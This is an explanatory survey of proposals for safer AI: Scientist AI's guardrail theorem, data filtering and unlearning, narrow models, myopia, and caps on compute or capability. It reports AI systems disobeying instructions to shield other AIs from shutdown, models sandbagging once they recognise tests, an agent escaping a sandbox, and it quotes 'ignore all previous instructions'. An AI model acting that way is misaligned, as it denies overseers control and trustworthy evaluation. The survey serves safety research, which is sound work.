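The next step is to group all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, when the network's settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. If νₜ is the distribution of predictors after t steps of training, then at every step

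νₜ(dangerous predictors) ≤ C × R

The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the initial share of dangerous predictors times the factor by which training multiplies that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If training multiplies it by a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any probability.

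The proof is short. The dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The proof also assumes that training never reaches a set of predictors that had no chance of occurring at initialisation. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one accepts the limit on C, and they say that neither C nor R can be directly computed in practice. The theorem is sound, but how reassuring it is depends on whether C and R are both small.

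### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot that severely harms 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

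The authors call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent. That would be a poor assumption, because a predictor that wrongly treated one kind of flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason.

An appendix gives a sharper version of the result that allows for some of this. It limits the dangerous share in one band to exp(K + M + log N − dΨ). N counts the patterns of error that could lead to the harm, K and M measure how far training and the random starting point favour those patterns, and dΨ measures how rare the patterns are among predictors with similar training error. The authors expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms because d, roughly the number of questions on which predictors can differ, is enormous. They acknowledge that dΨ could become very small if the harmful errors lie in a direction in which a great many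 predictors vary.

In the interview, Bengio explained the level of protection by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" An untrained network is harmless largely because it is incompetent. But R covers every band a random network has any chance of landing in, including bands of very accurate predictors that it would reach only by luck. The theorem therefore requires dangerous predictors to be rare among competent predictors too. The paper states this stronger claim openly, but supports it with an argument about geometry, not with measurements.

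C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. This seems reasonable for deliberate selection, but training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if something it rewards, such as a certain way of simplifying the world, tends to occur alongside underestimating the harm.

### Single answers and long sequences

The guardrail checks each answer separately, while the theorem applies to everything the system releases. An answer that doubles the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 is allowed under a threshold of 1. If four more answers each double the odds, the probability reaches about 0.03, even though each of the five answers was allowed.

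Bengio and colleagues therefore add the assumption that a guardrail based on the perfect posterior would keep the total rise within A. If this were false, even a perfectly honest predictor would count as dangerous by their definition. They suggest limiting the total risk across the system's answers, but leave the details to future work. The theorem's definition of danger thus covers whole sequences of answers, but the theorem does not show that checking each answer makes a sequence safe.

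The harms that the argument does not cover also include misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the behaviour of agents built around the predictor. The theorem applies to a single predictor, not several interacting ones. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data so that honest answers lead to harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

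The proposal excludes misuse, which is a large gap. The guardrail would refuse some harmful requests, but someone who controlled the system could remove it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access would need to be restricted and regulated. For a public version, they suggest allowing only factual questions and refusing questions about what agents would do, because a user could get a plan for making a drug by asking how an expert chemist would make it.

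### Could goals arise inside the predictor?

Removing goals from the training objective might not keep them out of the trained network. Dung and Mai (2025) examined the original proposal in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and thought that agency might emerge naturally, "perhaps even almost inevitably", in sufficiently capable systems. To predict the result of a difficult experiment, the network may have to decide which possibilities to examine and in what order. A network that became good at this might contain an inner optimiser, a process that pursues its own aims.

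Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to either reveal its aims in the Explainer's written reasoning, where people could find them, or distort many harm estimates, and training penalises every departure from the posterior. They admit that beliefs the network cannot put into words might never reach the Explainer. This is part of the unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

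The penalty protects less than it seems to, because training error is an average over a very large number of questions. The paper requires training to give real weight to questions about harm as a group, but a few rare questions within that group could still carry very little weight. A predictor that was accurate almost everywhere and wrong only on those questions would have a low training error. The paper again responds that such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, so the strength of this objection depends on the sizes of C and R.

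A system might also do harm without any goals. Dung and Mai suggest that a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools, even if it initially lacked agency. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent. The 2026 predictor returns probabilities rather than plans, but a person could propose such a plan and ask how likely it is to succeed. The guardrail would then have to detect that the agent was dangerous, which might be harder than answering the question about cancer.

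### Human aims in human text

People write to persuade, flatter, threaten and deceive, and a model that learns to continue their sentences learns to do these things too. The forum post argues that Scientist AI would be hard to build without human text, and that training on such text again produces a model that can play a malicious character.

Bengio shares the worry about ordinary language models. In the interview, he pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He found this hard to explain as a by-product of reward but easy as imitation, since people protect others like themselves. LawZero also cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way.

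Contextualisation is meant to let the predictor read about an aim without adopting it. A threat in a novel becomes a record that an author wrote a threat, and the predictor's task is to explain why the author wrote it. The instruction "ignore all previous instructions" likewise becomes a record that someone wrote those words, so LawZero expects such tricks to be much less effective.

The predictor still needs knowledge of human aims, since it cannot explain a liar's words without some model of lying. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could get ordinary next-word prediction from a good Scientist AI by asking the right questions, and they offer this as evidence that the design sacrifices no ability. If they are right, the system could still imitate a malicious person. Users are protected because a question about facts draws on a different part of what the system has learned. This protection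 depends on the predictor keeping "x is true" separate from "people say x" in fields where it has seen almost nothing except what people say. Bengio and colleagues list this separation among their assumptions and propose tests for it, such as asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that the answers are consistent.

### Would it be able to compete?

Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques against seven ways they might fail. They judged that Scientist AI avoids four of these failures, including deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims. Their summary table lists two other techniques as avoiding five. They also expected Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory.

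The forum post gives a reason to expect a non-agent to be weaker. Observing that two things occur together does not show which causes the other, so scientists often intervene to find out, and a system that never acts would seem to miss this evidence. Bengio answers that the predictor can learn from records of anyone's experiments and actions, and can estimate which new experiment people should run to best distinguish two theories. Such records do contain evidence about causes, so the objection does not show that a non-agent cannot understand causes. It does suggest that a non-agent might learn more slowly than a system that can try something and immediately see the result.

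Bengio expects training Scientist AI to need about as much computing power as training today's models, since it would use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. Using an equally capable predictor to monitor an existing agent would roughly double the cost of training, because a company would have to train both. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarised critics' fear that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

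### What anyone has built

The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor and no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and to retrain existing language models for the same objective. The retrained models would be cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply to them, because the argument requires training to start from a random point.

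Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to test their theorem's assumptions. Researchers would train many predictors, group them by training error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Finding none would be weaker evidence in the claim's favor, since a predictor that is dangerous only across thousands of coordinated answers would be easy to miss.

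## Can a model be kept narrow?

Scientist AI would have broad knowledge but no goals. A developer can instead restrict the subjects a model knows about. One way is to train it on a single kind of data, which produces systems like AlphaFold that cannot hold a conversation. Another is to train it on the broad data used for a general model, but remove one dangerous subject. A chatbot that has never read about virology can still help with tax law, programming and most of biology.

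| Method | What goes in | What changes in the model | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one domain | Data of one kind, such as protein sequences | It acquires only the patterns in that data | Accuracy at the task |
| Filtering | General text, minus one subject | It never learns most of that subject | Low scores on the subject, normal scores elsewhere, and the amount of retraining needed to undo the effect |
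| Unlearning | A finished model, with examples of what to lose and what to keep | Further training disrupts its use of the unwanted knowledge | As for filtering |
| Removable parts | Text labelled as wanted or unwanted | Unwanted knowledge collects in parts that developers then delete | As for filtering, after the deletion |
| Training a specialist from a generalist | Labels or examples that a general model produces | A small model acquires one skill | Accuracy and cost, compared with a larger model |

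### Training on one kind of data

ESM-2 is a family of protein language models trained on strings of letters that stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Developers hide some of the letters and adjust the model until it predicts them well. To do this, the model has to learn patterns in which proteins work, and researchers can then use it to predict the effect of a mutation. The training data contain nothing about people, money or computers, so the model has no way to learn how to write a phishing email.

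But a narrow model can still be dangerous. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out that developers typically let anyone download protein language models, and that someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. Some developers have therefore left subjects out of the training data for narrow models too. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but its developers excluded those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

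### Filtering a subject out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They aimed to keep out of the training data biology that is fairly harmless in itself but stands in for what someone planning a biological attack would need to know.

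They used a general language model to list technical terms, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. The strict version of the filter discarded all of these documents, about 8.4% of the main training set's documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

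The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer to a biology question without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss on tests of 53 other subjects, common sense, and reading comprehension. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original biology test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

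Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering had removed. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the best defences O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models.

Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of reversing the filter at less than $100. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Stephen Casper, who co-led the filtering study, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training attempts, which he made in a University of Oxford announcement. A better argument for the filter's durability is that the text needed to reverse it is hard to obtain. Making the benchmark and its datasets reportedly cost over $200,000, and a dangerous collection might be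 harder to assemble because it would need rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore stop people who have a computer but not the right material, and do much less against a well-informed group.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on habits. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be rude without precise knowledge, while a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents. It is harder to say whether filtering could withhold knowledge of people or of the model's own situation, because so much ordinary text touches on both.

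### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. A search tool that found the right page could therefore restore at least some of the information the filter had withheld.

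It is less clear how much capability a search tool would restore. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that the model can read an abstract but not whether it could piece together a whole field from search results. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone with such a search tool could look up the information without the model. But a more capable model would presumably do more with the same pages, and the one tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

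Circuit breaking, one of the defences for finished models, stopped models from using the supplied text by scrambling their internal processing of the unwanted subject. Combining it with filtering covered more cases than either did alone, but no defence in the study worked against further training and supplied text used together.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness. It could train one model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The limit would then depend on both the model and the interface.

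### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents from the training data is a crude way to limit what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional French quotations in them. A document filter can remove such a quotation only by discarding the whole page.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because the models they could train were too small to show any really dangerous ability. In the more thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and never trained the model to predict it.

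An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one 7,000th of the training computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its performance fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences.

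Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with protein models when they trained versions of ESM-2 with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was on a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

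Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens out of a model's training data made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model that knows no medicine to be bad at recognising them. After the same refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more non-medical questions. Rathi and Radford think it learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which would also explain why it was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

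### Why unlearning has lasted less well

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it takes much less compute than training a new one. A common method, called RMU, pushes the model's internal response to unwanted text towards random noise while keeping its response to other text about the same. Immediately afterwards, unlearning can look more effective than filtering. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model was worse at predicting medical text than their filtered ones.

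But the effect of unlearning wore off sooner. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed only one-thirteenth as much medical text as the token-filtered model to return to normal. The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in place and mostly changes whether the model uses it. Rathi and Radford argue that models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone cleanly remove one subject after training.

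Further training can remove a safeguard even when no one intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the unwanted biology stayed the same. A hospital or law firm that adapted a model to its own documents might remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

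In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied the suppression during the original training. They removed medical documents from the training data, then after every 50 ordinary training steps added one that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text each model with about a billion parameters then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

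| Treatment | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made recovery take about 20 times as much training as filtering alone did, up from three times in the smallest model. But the two million tokens needed are still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

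The figures are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their writing style, which is easier than learning to answer questions about diseases. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one throughout retraining.

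### Putting knowledge where it can be removed

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls where it stores the knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), unwanted text changes only a reserved group of parameters. The training program switches that group off for ordinary text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

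*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Hazardous text trains only certain target experts, and general text bypasses them. Hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should fade because training on general text no longer reinforces it.

Maiwald and colleagues note that this approach has an advantage over filtering, because one training run can produce two models. The developer could release the version without the dangerous part and keep the complete one for trusted users. Rathi and Radford add that such methods should, in principle, cope better with badly labelled data. Neither advantage solves the problem of overlap between subjects. Much of the chemistry of fertilisers is also the chemistry of explosives, and a developer has to decide whether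 to treat it as dangerous.

### Training specialists from generalists

General models can also help make narrow ones. To mark the medical words in their training data, Rathi and Radford needed a labeller that took little enough compute to run over all of it. They found 600 internal features that responded to medical content in a general language model with 9 billion parameters, and used those features to label a sample of about 8 million tokens. Then they trained much smaller networks on the labels.

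One specialist, a pair of networks with 122 million parameters in total, scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed medical words and false alarms. A general-purpose network three times the size scored 0.81. The specialist received only a yes or no for each token from the general model, so it could pick up very little of the larger model's broader abilities.

OpenAI used a different method to make a protein specialist, GPT-4b micro. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes training the model on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. According to a passage from OpenAI quoted in Hacker News' *Accelerating life sciences research*, the company started from a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o to make use of that model's existing knowledge. A specialist made this way may retain a good deal of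 knowledge unrelated to proteins, so its intended use is a poor guide to its limits. Both methods need a general model to exist somewhere, even if only the developer can use it.

### Can specialists compete?

AlphaFold is the standard example of a valuable narrow system, but general models have begun to challenge specialised ones in protein work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models had designed new proteins using reasoning and ordinary program code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. A partner company made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets.

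The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared this rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reported that 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target. Results differed on other tasks.

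| Task | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small proteins that bind a target (laboratory) | GPT-6.2, with specialists' help: 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment (computer test) | OpenAI's unreleased model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein (computer test) | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence | Weak | AlphaFold's speciality |

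GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the task with the fixed fragment, and oaoage notes that some of the models may have memorised parts of the computer tests. Even so, a general model has overtaken specialists at some of their own tasks, though not yet at AlphaFold's original one.

People who favour narrow AI can accept all of this. They argue that most valuable work consists of particular tasks, and that a specialist is cheaper to run, easier to test and unable to do much else. Eric Drexler has proposed meeting broad needs with many specialised problem-solvers. A protein-design model that succeeds slightly less often than a general model might be well worth having if it cannot write malware.

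The reply is that the leading models are strong because they are broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes their usefulness to the wide range of knowledge and abilities they develop in training. In the protein work, for example, 凤凰网 reports that for one target the model proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that interaction. This took biology, geometry and programming, and a scientist could give the instructions in plain language.

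Filtering experiments show that a developer can remove one subject from the training data with little loss of performance on the others. In Maiwald and colleagues' larger models, leaving out viruses even slightly improved one kind of prediction about other proteins. But a language model trained without virology is still a general model. Making a narrow model would mean removing nearly every subject but one, and experiments that remove one subject are weak evidence of what that would do.

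Specialising a general model, however, may not improve it much. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers to selected life-science customers, scored 0.751 on a test of biological data analysis, while the general GPT-5.4 scored 0.732, according to figures collected by the website prg-sh. General models can also use narrow ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from June 2026 or later, describes a general model that excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design software. A company with such a model also gets the strengths of narrow models, so it has little commercial reason to sell only narrow ones.

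Companies can more easily remove a single subject from a model's training data, but they disclose little about how far they do this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or whether the filtering had worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training data, but put off filters tailored to individual harms until future models.

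## Can a model's understanding of its situation, or its overall level of intelligence, be capped?

Some researchers propose withholding knowledge of people from an AI system, rather than knowledge of viruses. A system that had never learned how people think would struggle to deceive them, even if doing so would serve its goals. Other proposals would prevent a system from planning far ahead, or cap its overall ability regardless of subject.

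### Keeping people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give reasons to be cautious about AGI designs that use human models, by which they mean anything in a system that represents what people prefer or imitates how they think and behave. Much safety research relies on such models. Nobody can write down human values precisely, so researchers hope a system can learn them from people's choices and approval.

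Limiting what a system learns about people guards mainly against manipulation. A system that knows a great deal about people could easily discover that a false report would get its plan approved, while one that knows almost nothing about them would first have to work out that anyone reads its reports, and then what would mislead the reader.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI that takes this approach. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal processing, to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model might design a stronger alloy without representing the engineer who asked for it.

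The main objection to keeping a system ignorant of people is that it interferes with human oversight. People who inspect a system's reasoning and correct it also give it evidence about themselves, including what they check and what they miss. A developer who strictly keeps a system from modeling people therefore has to give up this oversight, which might improve safety more than ignorance would.

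STEM AI would also do little to prevent misuse. A model that couldn't trick its operator could still help a malicious operator with chemistry, so it might need a subject filter as well. And a developer would have to replace the usual training data rather than trim it, because so much ordinary text reveals something about people.

### Shortening the planning horizon

A system that plans far ahead can gain from actions that only help it later, such as acquiring computing power or behaving well until people stop checking. Aguirre suggests training "myopic" systems, whose planning ability is deliberately weak.

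In reinforcement learning, developers can shorten a system's time horizon by multiplying future rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. Suppose a system can give up 1 point now for extra computing power that will earn it 10 points 20 steps later. With a factor of 0.95, those 10 points are worth 10 × 0.95^20 ≈ 3.6 now, so getting the computing power is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth only about 0.12, so it isn't. But if the 10 points arrived after five steps, they would be worth about 3.3 even at the lower factor. Discounting therefore discourages slow schemes much more than quick ones. Only a factor of zero, which makes only the present step count, removes the incentive for both.

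Training a system on short-term rewards doesn't remove its ability to plan, either. Suppose people rate each answer as soon as they read it, and someone asks for the first step of a five-year business plan. The system earns a high rating by thinking five years ahead. The limit works as intended, because the system gains nothing from how those five years turn out, but a person could still carry out the plan. A stricter limit that weakened planning itself would make the system worse at the long tasks that companies now sell agents to do.

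### Can a model work out what its developers withheld?

All of this assumes a model won't recover what its developers left out. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether language models could work out a fact that none of their training documents stated.

The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on 25,225 records of distances and compass directions between these cities and others that kept their real names. One record put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. Every point on a circle around Sydney fits that record, so it can't locate the city alone, but the circles from several such records all cross near Paris. The researchers used only named cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no record would reveal a city's location by linking it to a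 nearby one.

Ten models were trained in this way and then questioned without being shown any of the records. On average, they named the disguised city correctly 56% of the time. They could also use the city's identity to answer a multiple-choice question about local food. When the options included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish a probability of 57%.

The researchers also tested a model without the extra training by putting up to 200 records in its prompt and not letting it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed. The successful models therefore probably made the connection during training, without writing down any step that a person could have read.

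GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable in both. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge, which would take much more complex reasoning. The city task was also easier than recovering a whole subject. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a new label to those facts. A model trained without virology has far fewer relevant facts to connect a clue to. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed at chance on the biology removed from their training data, although the data still contained plenty of other biology. Those models were small, and a larger one might recover more.

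### Knowing about training and tests

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for example that it is an AI, that people are training it, or that a conversation is a test. A model without this knowledge couldn't deliberately behave well when people were checking and badly when they weren't.

But training can give a model some understanding of its situation even if no document does. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of insecure code could then describe the habit in sentences such as "The code I write is insecure". *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar case, in which models that had learned to choose risky options called themselves risky. Nobody had told the models what the examples had in common. *Out-of-Context Abduction*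 (2025) groups such results with the city experiment because in both a model infers a pattern from many separate observations.

Training a model on documents about AI systems can change its behaviour too. In a 2023 experiment that *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* also covers, researchers trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Published descriptions of safety tests, and of how earlier models behaved in them, might similarly affect a model's behaviour.

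By mid-2026, models that recognise tests had become a practical problem for testers, because such models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Safety researchers were therefore looking for tests that would still work on these models.

It would be hard to keep a useful system from understanding its situation. An agent at work needs to know what tools it has and whose instructions to follow. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to help run safety tests, and those systems have to know how tests work. Even if a developer removed every document about AI testing, the tests themselves would still contain clues, such as an invented company whose files all lead to the same opportunity to misbehave.

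### Capping computation

Capping a model's overall level of intelligence doesn't require keeping any particular fact from it. Aguirre proposes legal limits on computation, which tends to increase a model's ability and is much easier to measure than ability itself. The computation used to produce any model's output, including its training, could not exceed 10^27 operations, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second.

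In March 2025 the first figure was higher than the total for any existing system. Aguirre roughly converts the second to the speed of 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip at the time. A cluster running at that speed would take about four months to perform 10^27 operations. The speed limit is there because people might be unable to supervise a system that worked far faster than they do, even if it were no more intelligent.

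A developer might try to get around the first limit through distillation, which means training a huge model and then using its answers to train a small one. Aguirre's accounting therefore adds the huge model's training to the small one's total. For the speed limit, it counts connected networks as one system, so a developer could not get around the limit by splitting a system into parts.

Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The caps on computation are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, and Aguirre doubts they would stop a weaker AGI that could still badly disrupt society.

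Limits on computation would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in about two and a half years. Aguirre's plan lets an international agency lower the limit to compensate.

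Figures from Anthropic suggest that the limit may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed much higher totals.

By Anthropic's own count, all of those models were at least a factor of ten below Aguirre's proposed cap. If any of them learned from a larger model's answers, its total would be higher under Aguirre's accounting. The models would also have been exempt from the registration rule in the 2023 US executive order on AI, now rescinded, which applied from 10^26 operations.

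To stop such models, a government would need a cap below 10^26 operations, and a lower cap means watching many more organisations. By Aguirre's figures, about 1,000 of the newest chips of early 2025, worth around $50 million, could perform 10^26 operations in four months at full speed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described Anthropic's figures as really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on checking computation. Some of those proposals assume that only large, monitored clusters could train a dangerous model.

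In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the outcome depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its 2026 models, so training the strongest may have taken more than 10^26 operations. A cap can still limit the largest training run at any time, but a fixed cap cannot keep AI at a fixed level of ability, and each reduction makes the cap harder to enforce.

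### Capping the level itself

A cap on computation limits what goes into training, so it misses gains in efficiency. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed instead to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

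OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed it eight days earlier as a measure that companies could share. To calculate it, researchers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For *n* words,

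perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three words and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss. A limit on ability would set a minimum loss for every company's models.

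Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Some evidence supports this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many other tests have become obsolete. Perplexity also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train a predictor, an improvement that a count of operations would miss.

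Pretraining loss is now falling quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. A limit set near today's level would therefore soon start to constrain new models. However, OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change of pace may be an artefact of the measurement.

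But a perplexity score doesn't show how far a model exceeds people. When OpenAI released its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. For now the proposal depends on companies restraining themselves. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November. Both measures were voluntary and temporary.

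### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thinks loss is a poor limit on its own because it misses much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warned that a limit based on loss alone would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and time to find better ways to train models.

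Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
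|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

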